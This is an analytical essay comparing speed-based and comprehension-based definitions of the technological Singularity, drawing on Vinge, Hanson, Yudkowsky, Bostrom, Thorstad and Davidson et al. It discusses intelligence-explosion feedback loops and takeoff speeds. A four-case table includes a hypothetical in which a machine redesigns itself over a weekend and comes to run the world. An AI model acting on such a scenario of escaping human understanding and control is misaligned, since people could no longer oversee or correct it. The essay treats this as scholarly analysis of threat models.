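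They also argued that the date could be trusted because it could be predicted more precisely as time passed. They calculated that, with the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the uncertainty had fallen to about ten years.

The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were roughly 3 billion. For mid-2026 it gives more than 470 billion, while the US Census Bureau's projection for July 2026 was 8.2 billion, according to Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026). The formula reached 8.2 billion in 2004. For any date after mid-November 2026, it gives no real number.

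Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that choosing that day was a joke. The fitted date for infinite population had a margin of 5.5 years either way. Even if that date is moved to the latest point in the range, in 2032, and the rest of the formula is unchanged, it gives about 31 billion people for mid-2026, far more than the actual population.

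The growth rate stopped rising about thirty years before world population diverged from the formula, so a forecaster who watched only the totals would still have seen a good fit. Growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963, three years after the paper appeared, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) notes. The formula, which led to an infinite population, gave only about 1.5 per cent for that year. The rate then fell, although the formula had it rising to almost 3 per cent by 1993. The faster early growth at first offset the later shortfall, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter only around 1993.

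Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the formula but slightly unfair to the paper, which called for a way to reduce the average family to just over two children. The paper's prediction depended on a condition that was not met.

No population can be infinite, so if a fitted curve reaches infinity on some date, the curve must fail by then. The date doesn't show whether the curve will fail early or late, or what will replace it. Thorstad uses the case to make a similar point about machine intelligence, that evidence of accelerating growth so far is not yet evidence that the acceleration will last through many more orders of magnitude.

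### Looking for a Singularity in the economy

In a post of 7 September 1998, the economist Hanson proposed judging Vinge's claim by growth in world product, the total output of the world economy, which is easier to measure than intelligence. He thought the central issue was timing, since Vinge expected changes within a few years that most people would accept only over a billion years.

Hanson took Vinge to be saying that progress speeds up as the processors driving it get faster. He objected that growth had increased greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although human brains ran no faster. He added that computers had become enormously faster over the last century without much effect on growth. Hal Finney answered that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total thinking power to matter, and that this would change within decades. Hanson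 replied that even if total computing power came to dominate the economy, the economy would perhaps double every two years, compared with every 23 years at 3 per cent annual growth. He was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge.

The growth laws imply that if an economic Singularity is on its way, the percentage growth rate should rise as the economy gets larger. The record up to 2013 did not meet this test. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) described world growth over many decades as roughly exponential, which means the rate was roughly constant. Even a growth rate that rises forever need not make output infinite at a finite date, so an economist has to decide whether a Singularity requires that or only rising growth.

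Another test is to look for the parts of a process that are not speeding up. Thorstad takes this reasoning from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues and applies it to algorithms. If nine-tenths of a process can run faster and one-tenth cannot, the whole can never become more than ten times faster. Speeding up the nine-tenths by a factor of 10 makes the whole 5.3 times faster, and a factor of 100 makes it 9.2 times faster. In an economy, a few slow industries can likewise limit total growth even when most industries progress rapidly, so their growth is at least as important to track as that of the fastest industries when looking for an economic Singularity.

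Yudkowsky warned against treating an economic speed-up and an intelligence explosion as the same thesis. Hanson had modelled an economy in which computers run copies of human brains, and found that it would double in size within months. That economy would meet almost any economic test for a Singularity, even if nobody in it were smarter than the smartest person alive today. Most writers, however, expect superhuman intelligence to cause a Singularity. Thorstad also separates claims about the growth of intelligence, which he criticizes, from a group of weaker economic claims. He says the economic claims are contentious but deserve serious consideration, and refers readers to the economist William Nordhaus for them.

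### Returns on intelligence

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper replaces his old series with the question of how much further improvement a mind gets from using its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction dies out if k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron, is below 1, and grows if k is above 1.

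In Fermi's reactor, each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more (k = 1.0006), and output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out with a delay, and without them k would have been below 1. If the prompt neutrons alone had given k = 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast for the same return per fission. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion had included neither the return on each improvement nor the time it takes to arrive.

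Yudkowsky sketches three outcomes, without claiming that they are the only ones. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns are poor. A machine as clever as John von Neumann is possible, but the easy discoveries are gone, and millions of such machines achieve little more than one. In an "intelligence combustion", a view he attributes roughly to Hanson, machines gradually take over more of the world's thinking, and the time the economy takes to double falls to between a month and a year. In an "intelligence explosion", the first machine to get good returns rewrites its own software or acquires more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. People who define the Singularity by speed usually have the third outcome in mind, but the second is also far faster than anything in economic history.

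Thorstad thinks the third outcome very unlikely. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, and disputes only the claimed growth in their intelligence. His arguments therefore apply directly to the Singularity as defined by speed, but have little bearing on whether machines that improved slowly might one day become impossible to understand.

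Thorstad's main empirical argument is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the easy ones go first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Such declines compound. If every improvement to a machine took 10 per cent more work than the one before, then after fifty improvements the next would take about 117 times as much work as the first. Thorstad sees no reason for machines to escape this, because the difficulty lies in the problems, whoever works on them. Physical limits add to the difficulty. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars.

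He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, researchers found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

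This last point is weaker than it looks. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where every extra 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten. A program whose rating rises linearly, by 400 points every few years, therefore improves its odds exponentially. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a measure that shows exponential improvement, and they could do so by converting his Elo ratings to odds, though those odds may not measure intelligence.

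Thorstad's replies to the positive arguments are stronger. Chalmers defended the claim that more intelligent designers always build proportionately more intelligent systems, citing the gap between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person would have designed. Thorstad answers that this single example comes from the very beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the proportion holds after many rounds of improvement. Bostrom argued that a machine might improve quickly by absorbing a huge library or by running on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible but finds no reason to think they would continue long enough.

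### Software that improves software

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) accept that research gets harder and ask whether machine researchers could improve faster than the difficulty rises. They describe three feedback loops. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, and work with robots to build more chips. They expect people to automate the software loop first. It also has the shortest delay, since training a leading model takes about three months, while a new chip factory takes years.

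Their test for acceleration is r, the number of times output doubles each time research input doubles. In a simple model, AI does all the research and there are no delays or physical limits. Doubling the software's quality again requires the total research done so far to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and software that is twice as good does research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

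| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Course of growth if the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | Slows down for good |
| 1 | The same | Exponential, one doubling a year |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | Infinite after about 9 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | Infinite after about 2.5 years |

Davidson and colleagues report an estimate of 1.2 for software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table uses these values. The range covers slowing, exponential and hyperbolic growth, so they put the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent. They raise it to about 75 per cent with chip design added, and to about 90 per cent with chip production added as well. These figures leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

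They do not expect anything to become infinite. They estimate that software improvements could multiply the effective computing power behind AI by about 10 trillion before reaching physical limits. If growth did accelerate, it would follow a hyperbolic curve for a while and then level off, as world population is doing. How much would happen before it levelled off is an open question.

The disagreement with Thorstad is narrower than the titles of the two papers suggest. Both sides assume diminishing returns, and Thorstad mentions an earlier model by Davidson that includes them. They disagree about whether returns diminish slowly enough for an explosion, and about how long that would last. Thorstad's complaint about Chalmers still has some force on the question of duration, because estimates of r come from past research, and an explosion would require the same relationship to hold far beyond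 the conditions of that research. Even very rapid measured progress in AI would be evidence about only part of that relationship. But estimates ranging from 0.4 to 3.6 do not support great confidence that the explosion will fail, either. Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence is most persuasive against the most extreme versions, where growth stays hyperbolic until machines are thousands of times more intelligent than people.

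### What counts as sudden

In Yudkowsky's series, every doubling takes the machines two years of their own time. Measured in that time, progress is a steady exponential with no end, but in calendar time the whole series takes four years. On Hanson's scale of a hundred thousand years, a transition lasting a century would look like a vertical line. A definition based on speed therefore needs a reason to use the human calendar, although that seems the natural choice for an event in human history. Kurzweil's reason is that people would no longer be able to keep up, which makes the speed definition depend on human understanding.

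The choice of quantity matters just as much. Davidson and colleagues estimate that in recent years a thousandfold increase in effective computing power has produced one step in ability about as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models. Their 10-trillion-fold increase from software therefore comes to about four such steps. Whether that counts as an explosion or only as brisk progress depends on which of the two numbers a definition uses. Finney raised a related possibility in 1998, that laboratories would produce ideas far faster than society could use them. A Singularity would then show up in a count of inventions but not in economic statistics.

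The curves have no threshold at which growth becomes fast. An exponential curve looks steep near the right-hand edge of any graph, wherever the graph stops. A hyperbolic curve ends at a particular date, but no earlier point on it marks where fast growth begins. On von Foerster's curve, doubling the population took about half of the time remaining before the end date both in the year 1000, when that was about five centuries, and in 1960, when it was 34 years.

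Defining the Singularity by speed therefore requires a threshold, and the proposed ones differ widely. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it takes months or years. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano based a test for slow takeoff on successive doublings of world output. Davidson and colleagues call any exact threshold for an intelligence explosion "fairly arbitrary" and decline to set one. They also allow that an explosion might involve no lasting acceleration, if replacing human researchers sped up progress greatly once and the pace then held steady. An economy that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold in a decade. That would count as a Singularity if the threshold were one-year doublings, but not if it were Vinge's hard takeoff of less than 100 hours.

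## Defining the Singularity by the limits of human understanding

The comprehension definition doesn't require a growth threshold, because a world that people cannot understand could arrive at any pace. But "cannot understand" is no more exact than "extremely fast", since people can fail to understand things in several ways, some much more serious than others.

### Four kinds of failure

Vinge's critics did not all mean the same thing when they attacked his word "unknowable". Nielsen read it as "unpredictable", while Hanson took it as a claim about whether one kind of mind can grasp another. At least four failures could make the future unintelligible:

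- Prediction fails when people cannot say what will happen, or even which outcomes are more likely than others.
- Explanation fails when people can see a result but cannot work out how anyone reached it.
- Imagination fails when people cannot picture what it would be like to live a certain kind of life.
- Keeping up fails when people could understand events if they had time, but the events do not wait for them.

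In ordinary life, each of these limits can occur without the others. Meteorologists can explain a storm that they could not have predicted a month earlier. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years, and predicted its effects well, before anyone could explain how it worked. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a biologist may know how a bat steers by echoes and still have no idea what this is like for the bat. A chess player can study the record of a speed game that was too quick to follow at the board.

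A failure to keep up is, by definition, one that more time would fix. More time may or may not fix the other three failures. Someone who calls the future unintelligible could therefore be making a modest claim or an extraordinary one. The claim is modest if it means only that nobody can predict the future, since nobody can predict next year's share prices either, and few people would call the stock market a Singularity.

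### The goldfish

Vinge argued for the extraordinary claim mostly by analogy with animals. He told Kelly that the closest comparison for the end of the human era was "the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom". *Remembering Vernor Vinge* by More quotes a more vivid version from 1997. Vinge said you could use a time machine to bring the novelist Mark Twain forward to that year and explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but a goldfish given the same lessons would remain "permanently clueless".

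Twain, who died in 1910, lacks information, but the goldfish couldn't use that information even if it had it. Technical progress had so far left people in Twain's position, able to catch up with whatever they had missed. Vinge expected that after the Singularity people would be like the goldfish, unable to understand further progress even if it were explained to them.

Vinge's conclusion depends on the claim that people would understand superhuman minds as little as goldfish understand people. The goldfish is good evidence that some minds can never learn some things, but it doesn't support this claim. A goldfish also could not predict, explain or imagine what people did in 1997, so the analogy gives no reason to expect people to fail in one of these ways rather than another.

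Hanson attacked the second claim by denying that minds form a single scale on which every creature is incomprehensible to those far enough below it. He argued that theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a very wide range of ideas, and restricted ones, which cannot. Humans became general systems when they acquired general language. Goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they cannot understand anything abstractly, not because the gap is so large. A superhuman mind would also be a general system, however far ahead of humans it was.

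Hanson accepted that people might need new concepts to understand such a mind, but he saw little reason to think they could not develop these concepts or have them explained. He pointed to how much researchers had learned about quantum computers in a few years of serious work.

Damien Sullivan used the theory of computation to make a similar case. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any procedure that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Sullivan thought that many people could act as such machines. If so, a human mind would differ from a superhuman one as a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory differs from one with 16 megabytes. A difference in kind would be like the one between any computer and a wristwatch, and Sullivan considered it a matter of faith to believe that such a difference separates human and superhuman minds.

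This argument is weakest on memory, as Sullivan partly conceded when he allowed that some ideas might have too many parts for a human mind to hold. A person can also carry out a procedure without understanding it. For example, a clerk with pencil and paper could work through every step of a program that plays brilliant chess without learning anything about chess.

Suppose a superhuman mind wrote a proof with a billion simple steps. One person checking a step every second for eight hours a day would take 95 years to finish. Hanson responded to such cases by arguing that individuals have limits on the complexity they can handle but humanity as a whole does not, since groups already manage systems that no member could manage alone. A thousand people could check the proof in about five weeks and would then know that it was correct, but none of them would know why the theorem was true. Anyone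 who adopts the comprehension definition has to decide whether this counts as understanding.

Hanson's argument is therefore strong against the goldfish analogy but weaker as a guarantee that people could understand anything. It gives a reason to think that humans could follow each part of what a superhuman mind does, but general language does not settle whether they could put the parts together.

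### Vinge's replies

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only some points that inclined him the other way. Several of these depended on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like. He had also found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years.

On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no greater than a human intellect. The conscious part of a human mind is probably a small part of the whole, and people depend on the rest for abilities such as creativity. A superhuman mind might have a similar conscious part but far larger unconscious machinery, which would make it far more creative and competent. It would seem a lot like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge borrowed here from Marvin Minsky's picture of the mind as a society of many agents, with the conscious part as the agent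 at the top.

In Vinge's moderate picture, people could perhaps talk with such a creature and imagine its life fairly well, but they might still be unable to explain its results. Most people cannot say how they recognise a face. A creature whose best ideas came from vast unconscious processing might be just as unable to say where they came from, even if it wanted to help.

By this time Vinge had replaced "completely unknowable" with "qualitatively less understandable" in the claim he was prepared to defend. Hanson, writing as a participant and not as the organiser, found it hard to object much to the new wording. He wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that he did not literally mean "unknowable", "though he for some reason still likes to use that word". Hanson also granted that higher technologies might make possible styles of thinking radically different from human ones, and then moved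 on to the question of timing.

Vinge had revised his claim, but his underlying view had changed less. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he said that he was probably "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people. He added that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

The softer claim is easier to believe, but it makes a poorer definition. Some earlier advances were arguably harder to understand than those before them, since far more people can explain a steam engine than a microprocessor. Another loss of that kind would hardly mark a break in history, so the definition depends on the word "qualitatively", which Vinge does not define. The word most naturally describes a loss of understanding that no amount of teaching could repair. Such a loss would put people in the goldfish's position,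 and Vinge had just conceded that he could not show this would happen.

### Predicting a mind without following it

In the first of the posts by Finney and colleagues, Hal Finney compared people with insects instead. He noted that insects probably understand nothing, so it makes little sense to ask whether they understand humans. He therefore asked about their instincts, the nearest thing they have to understanding. These instincts work as a model of the world that steers a butterfly toward flowers and away from predators.

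Finney then considered how well such models work on humans. Butterflies avoid large animals, which often saves them from people trying to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long thrived among people. These insects know nothing of human thought, but their instincts suit the few features of human behaviour that matter to them. Finney concluded that people might likewise make some simple, correct predictions about how superhuman minds would behave, without coming close to understanding them.

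But natural selection shaped insects' models of other animals over many generations of contact, by removing the insects whose models failed. Insects did not work these models out in advance, so Finney's comparison is better evidence that people could learn to live beside superhuman minds than that they could forecast what such minds would do. He also chose mostly species that do well among humans, and species that humans have wiped out would be less encouraging examples.

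Chess is a clearer case of successful prediction without understanding. In his post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky illustrated the strong Event Horizon claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to that claim, you would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move, and by the same reasoning nobody could predict anything about a future with superhuman minds.

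The premise is roughly right, but the conclusion does not follow. The skill that makes a program's moves hard to guess also makes it likely to win, so a spectator can predict the result without predicting the moves. On the Elo scale, a program rated 800 points above its opponent has expected odds of 100 to 1, so the spectator can forecast its victory with about 99 per cent confidence, leaving draws aside.

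This works because the spectator knows the program's goal and which moves the rules allow. People might know much less about a superhuman mind's goals or the limits on its actions. Two of the 1998 comments help fill these gaps, Bostrom's on goals and Nielsen's on limits.

Bostrom began from the fact that people will create the first superhuman minds or become them, and so should be able to influence what those minds value. Advanced technology would then give the minds great power to make the world fit their values. One could therefore argue that predicting the world after the Singularity only requires working out who will create the first superintelligence and what those people will value. Bostrom thought the number of plausible values was fairly small. Each would lead to a final state containing as much as possible of whatever the superintelligence valued, and once history was heading toward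 one of these states, it would not change course. He called this the "track hypothesis".

Bostrom granted that the final state might be hard to picture. Even if people knew that the goal was pleasure, they might be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter would produce the most of it, or to imagine how such extreme bliss would feel. He accepted that superhuman minds could in this sense be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, but he denied that this would stop people from predicting much of what the minds would do.

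The weakest step is inferring the machine's values from its creators' values. In 1998 Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would have unintended values only if someone made a serious mistake. By the time he wrote *Superintelligence*, he considered giving a machine the intended values a difficult, unsolved problem. If creators are likely to fail at this, their values are a poor guide to what will happen. He also expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. That forecast requires little knowledge of the machine's goal, because more matter and energy would help with almost any goal.

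Nielsen began by defining prediction as having reason to think some outcomes more probable than others, even without certainty. For example, the evidence before the 1996 American presidential election made it very likely that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, though nobody knew for certain. By this standard, the future would be completely unpredictable only if people had no reason to prefer any forecast to any other. Nielsen found it ridiculous to expect that, because physics already rules out some possibilities.

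His first example was Einstein's theory of relativity. It implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past, so faster-than-light communication is very probably impossible for any mind. In 1982, two groups of researchers found that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. People can therefore discover limits on future technologies without knowing what the technologies will be.

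Nielsen also gave an example from computer science, the Succinct Circuit Value problem. The task is to find the output of a logic circuit so large that it is given only as a compact description. He wrote that researchers had proved that neither an ordinary nor a quantum computer could solve the problem efficiently. This is slightly too strong, because the proof covers only ordinary computers, though few experts expect quantum computers to do better. A superhuman mind could not get around such a limit by being clever.

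Limits of this kind rule out some futures but do not determine which of the remaining ones will occur. Nielsen was not sure that anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve, which is difficult to forecast even in existing societies.

Vinge largely agreed with Nielsen about limits. He recalled once suggesting, perhaps through a fictional character, that after the Singularity any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and measure success objectively. He conceded that Nielsen's examples showed that some clear goals were not attainable. His earlier suggestion was itself a sweeping prediction about a period he had called unknowable. In his reply to Hanson, he also wrote that if there were a soft takeoff, speculation about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death", which makes sense only if some guesses about them are better than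 others.

Vinge suggested in his reply to Nielsen that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence and might take it for another force of nature. They might still be able to predict its behaviour, as sailors predicted the tides long before Newton explained them. The critics are therefore right that the future after a Singularity would not be completely unpredictable. But most of their examples concern what superhuman minds would or would not do, and give much less reason to think that people could explain how such minds reached their results.

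### Backlogs and depth limits

Kurzweil's definition combines the limits of understanding with the speed of change. He expects technological change to become so fast that people who have not enhanced their own intelligence cannot keep up. The first of three definitions in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* also combines the two, describing change so "rapid and deep" that people cannot form a useful picture of life after the Singularity. Many people expect this at a particular time, sometimes around 2035, but the definition does not require a date.

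"Rapid" and "deep" refer to different obstacles to understanding. Change that is too rapid creates a backlog of developments that people could understand but have not yet had time to absorb. If change is too deep, it exceeds a depth limit and people could not understand it however much time they had.

To see the difference, suppose a civilisation produces 1 unit of new knowledge in the first year and doubles its output each year after that, while people can absorb at most 10 units a year.

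| Year | New units | Units absorbed | Backlog at the end of the year | Years to clear it if output stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 32 | 10 | 28 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 64 | 10 | 82 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 512 | 10 | 948 | 94.8 |

For the first four years, people keep up easily and see no sign of trouble. If output stops after the sixth year, they clear the backlog of 28 units in 2.8 years. Suppose, though, that 4 of those 28 units are too deep for any human to understand. People would absorb the other 24 in 2.4 years, but the last 4 would remain forever. An observer who saw only the size of the backlog would not notice the depth limit until the backlog stopped shrinking.

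A large enough backlog affects an individual much as a depth limit does. If output stopped after the tenth year, people would need almost 95 years to catch up, and few adults would live that long. Faster learning would not help much while output kept doubling. If people could absorb 20 units a year instead of 10, the backlog would begin only one year later.

The two obstacles correspond to the two kinds of superhumanity in Vinge's 1993 essay. A weakly superhuman mind, which is like a human mind but faster, would produce a backlog, while a strongly superhuman mind might take people to a depth limit. Alexander Chislenko made a similar point about machines. He wrote that if computers can now match the intelligence of a small insect, a million times more speed and memory will produce only "a lot of very fast insects". Improving the quality of thought further would require better designs.

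Sullivan accepted that humans might face a backlog of things to understand, but not that some things would be beyond their understanding. He wrote that minds thinking a thousand times faster than humans might swamp everyone else, which he called a "practical singularity". He still believed that a broad-minded person with enough time and data could understand anything those minds did. Vinge wrote in his 1993 essay that progress without superhuman intelligence would bring a glut of riches that people never properly absorb, so for him a backlog alone would not be a Singularity. Under Kurzweil's definition, a large enough backlog could be one.

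Hanson doubted that a backlog would be new. In the posts by Finney and colleagues, Finney had suggested that a flood of new ideas might cause "social shear", with some people pushing ahead as fast as they could, others hanging back, and still others trying to hold society together. Hanson answered that there had always been many more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the rate at which society could absorb change had long limited economic growth.

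If Hanson is right, Kurzweil's definition needs a threshold for the size of the backlog, just as the speed definition needs one for the rate of growth. A definition based on a depth limit needs no such threshold, but people may be unable to distinguish something they do not yet understand from something they never will.

### Whose understanding counts

Kurzweil's definition applies to people who have not enhanced their intelligence, so those who have might never experience a Singularity. Vinge told Orban that he had heard this objection as early as 1982. After Vinge used the word "singularity" on a panel at Carnegie Mellon University, the roboticist Hans Moravec told him that he agreed with everything except the name. Moravec explained that the transition would be smooth and intelligible for the participants. "I intend to ride that curve," he said, "and it will be quite clear to me what's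 going on."

Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because of a more general form of the same objection. He pointed out that every prediction is made by an observer who estimates certain quantities a certain time ahead. Changing any of these moves the point where prediction fails. The observer need not be a single person. Chislenko expected that people without enhancements would be unable to keep up with change in many areas, but he thought that large research organisations might meanwhile have increasingly accurate models of the whole system.

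Michael Lorrey went further and argued that nobody would ever reach the horizon. He drew advancement as a curve that rises ever more steeply, with observers moving up it. As they move up, the steep part gets closer, but their intelligence also grows, so they see more of the curve. At every stage, they regard their own level as human and the superhuman as still ahead. "The singularity is ALWAYS in the future," Lorrey wrote. He did expect people at different levels to become unable to understand one another, as in an extreme generation gap.

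Lorrey's conclusion depends on how fast observers improve. Suppose a person can understand machines up to ten times as capable as themselves, and both start at the same level. If both double in capability every year, they stay equal and the horizon keeps receding, as Lorrey expected. If the machines double every year while the person improves by only 10 per cent, the machines are six times as capable as the person after three years and almost eleven times as capable after four, which is past the horizon. For people who do not improve at all, the machines pass it sooner. Lorrey assumed that amplified intelligence would keep pace with whatever it had to understand, but gave no reason to expect this.

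Vinge did not dispute that enhanced people might understand what was happening, and in his answer of 19 September he allowed that they might even take the change "in stride". But he objected that they might not be the same people afterwards. He compared the change to an embryo's growth into a child. He also cited the distributed computer systems that engineers were then designing, in which processes were far more changeable than a human self. He imagined similar systems in which some processes were at least as powerful as a human mind. It would then be hard to say which of them, if any, was the person who had entered the system.

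This answer has some force. A child understands many things that an embryo cannot, but nobody would say that the embryo has come to understand them. If enhancement changes a person that much, the resulting mind's ability to follow events does not show that humans can follow them. Moravec is confident that he would understand the curve, but he is assuming that he would still be the same person after enhancement.

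But the answer is less convincing when the change is gradual. Someone who became 10 per cent more capable every year would be almost eleven times as capable after 25 years. If that person remembered each earlier stage and never noticed a break, most people would probably say that the same person had kept up throughout. Vinge named both the speed and the size of change as threats to identity. Speed therefore matters to the comprehension definition, because it helps determine whether the mind that understands the new world is still the person who entered it.

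By 2008 Vinge took the gradual case more seriously. He told Orban that if the transition took years, people would probably benefit from enhancements along the way. His claim that smarter minds are beyond human understanding might then be true but "moot", because people would have become smarter themselves. He was uneasy that one part of society might instead absorb immense changes and move away from the rest. Those who moved ahead might understand the transition throughout, while those who stayed behind lived through a Singularity.

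## Whether a slow transition still counts

A technological transition can be fast or slow, and people may or may not be able to understand it, which gives four cases.

| | People can understand it | People cannot understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (days to a few years) | Computers run copies of human brains, and the economy doubles every few months. Nobody in it is smarter than the smartest person alive today. | A machine redesigns itself over a weekend. By Monday, minds that no human can follow run the world. |
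| Slow (decades or longer) | Machines gradually take over office work, factory work and research. People can still learn how each result came about. | Machines take over one science after another during sixty years of ordinary economic growth. By the end they produce medicines that no human could ever learn to explain. |

The weekend takeover is a Singularity under both definitions, and the gradual automation of work is one under neither. The economy of copied brains meets only the speed definition, while the sixty years of machine science meet only the comprehension definition. The boundary between the rows is rough because a ten-year transition is slow for a computer but fast for a government.

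### Vinge's soft takeoff

Vinge counted slow transitions as Singularities from at least 1998. In a message to the Extropians list on 16 September that year, he listed a soft takeoff, a hard takeoff and no Singularity as separate possibilities. He also ranked specific scenarios, though he called it foolish to bet. The first was a very hard takeoff that starts in networks of many small computing devices. The second was no Singularity, because programmers never learn to manage very complex software.

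Two other routes tied for third place. One is intelligence amplification, in which people use computers or biology to enhance their own minds. Vinge agreed that this might develop slowly, though it could then turn explosive. In the other, humanity and its machines become a single organism, which the writer Gregory Stock had named Metaman. Vinge expected Metaman to bring a very "gentle" takeoff. He recalled that someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference thought this version of the Singularity had happened centuries ago.

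In his 2005 talk, Vinge cited Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* as an example of a soft takeoff, so by his standards the best-known book on the subject describes a slow Singularity. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, which might start as a side effect of some innocent experiment or at the climax of an arms race, with no more warning than an avalanche. In his 1998 reply to More, he had already called a slow transition "ever so much safer" and said that he hoped for one. He evidently considered slow and sudden transitions two versions of the same event. If a Singularity had to be sudden, he would have been hoping for no Singularity.

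To get the safer version, Vinge wanted wide public research on intelligence amplification, partly because enhanced researchers might keep up with events as the runaway approached. But if they kept up all the way through, they would understand what was happening, and reduced understanding was one of the two points in his notion of the Singularity. The transition he hoped for would then count as a Singularity only from the viewpoint of people without enhancements.

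### The case for requiring speed

More thought a slow transition should be called a Surge rather than a Singularity. He expected a Surge because a superhuman mind would still have to act through the rest of the world, which would require money, time for experiments, and the cooperation of people, companies and slower machines. Businesses had used computers for decades before clear productivity gains appeared, since they first had to reorganise their work. More therefore thought enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. He granted that this would be rapid by historical standards, but he thought a Singularity required a break in the course of progress.

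More's reasons apply better to factories and institutions than to ideas, and he allowed that purely intellectual advances might meet less resistance. Machines could then develop theories that nobody could follow while the economy grew at an ordinary rate. A supporter of the comprehension definition would call this a Singularity, but More would call it at most a Surge, because he was looking for a sudden change in the rate of growth.

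In a post of 7 September 1998, Hanson argued that the idea of the Singularity has little content without its claim about timing. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would accept that superhuman AI may well appear in the next billion years, and that people today would find it very hard to envision the world that followed. Vinge's version was radical because he expected superhuman AI within decades and a world equally hard to envision within a few years after that. When Vinge acknowledged that the transition might be slower, Hanson replied that this showed Vinge was reasonable but didn't support the radical claim.

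Hanson is right that a claim with no time limit is close to a platitude, but he contrasts a few years with a billion and leaves out everything in between. A century is twenty times as long as five years, and still ten million times shorter than a billion. He also combines the question of when superhuman AI will arrive with the question of how long the transition will then take. Few people would call it obvious that superhuman machines will exist by 2050 and that by 2150 no human will be able to understand the world those machines have made, even though that transition takes a hundred years. Vinge told Broderick that superhuman intelligence was a comforting goal when people imagined it a million years away, and unsettling only in the near historical future, and a century is near enough to count.

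### A million years

Yudkowsky took the same long view as Hanson but drew the opposite conclusion. In the posts by Finney and colleagues, he asked whether the world will seem to have gone through a Singularity after a million years. Hanson's thoughtful person would say yes. Yudkowsky thought anyone who says yes has already accepted the Singularity, but Hanson saw nothing radical in that answer.

Anyone who says a slow transition still counts is comparing two distant points and ignoring the path between them. Latin turned into French so gradually that parents and children could always talk to each other, yet Julius Caesar would not be able to follow a conversation in Paris today. He could learn French in a year or two, though. If people in the distant future differ from us only as Parisians differ from Caesar, their world will be unfamiliar, but anyone who studies it could understand it.

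Vinge's closest analogy for the Singularity, the rise of humankind among the animals, was extremely slow by human standards. The last ancestors that humans share with chimpanzees lived several million years ago, and no amount of teaching would have enabled them to understand a parliament. Yet the change from them to us was gradual, and parents in every generation could understand their children.

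A change can pass beyond human understanding at any pace, but it is odd to call it a Singularity if nobody ever meets anything they can't understand. The definition requires an observer with a mind like ours who is still alive at the end of the change. After sixty years there would be billions of such people, but after a million years evolution and enhancement might have left none. Yudkowsky's question therefore gives a good reason to count a transition that takes decades as a Singularity, but a much weaker reason to count one that takes a million years.

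### Singularities in the past

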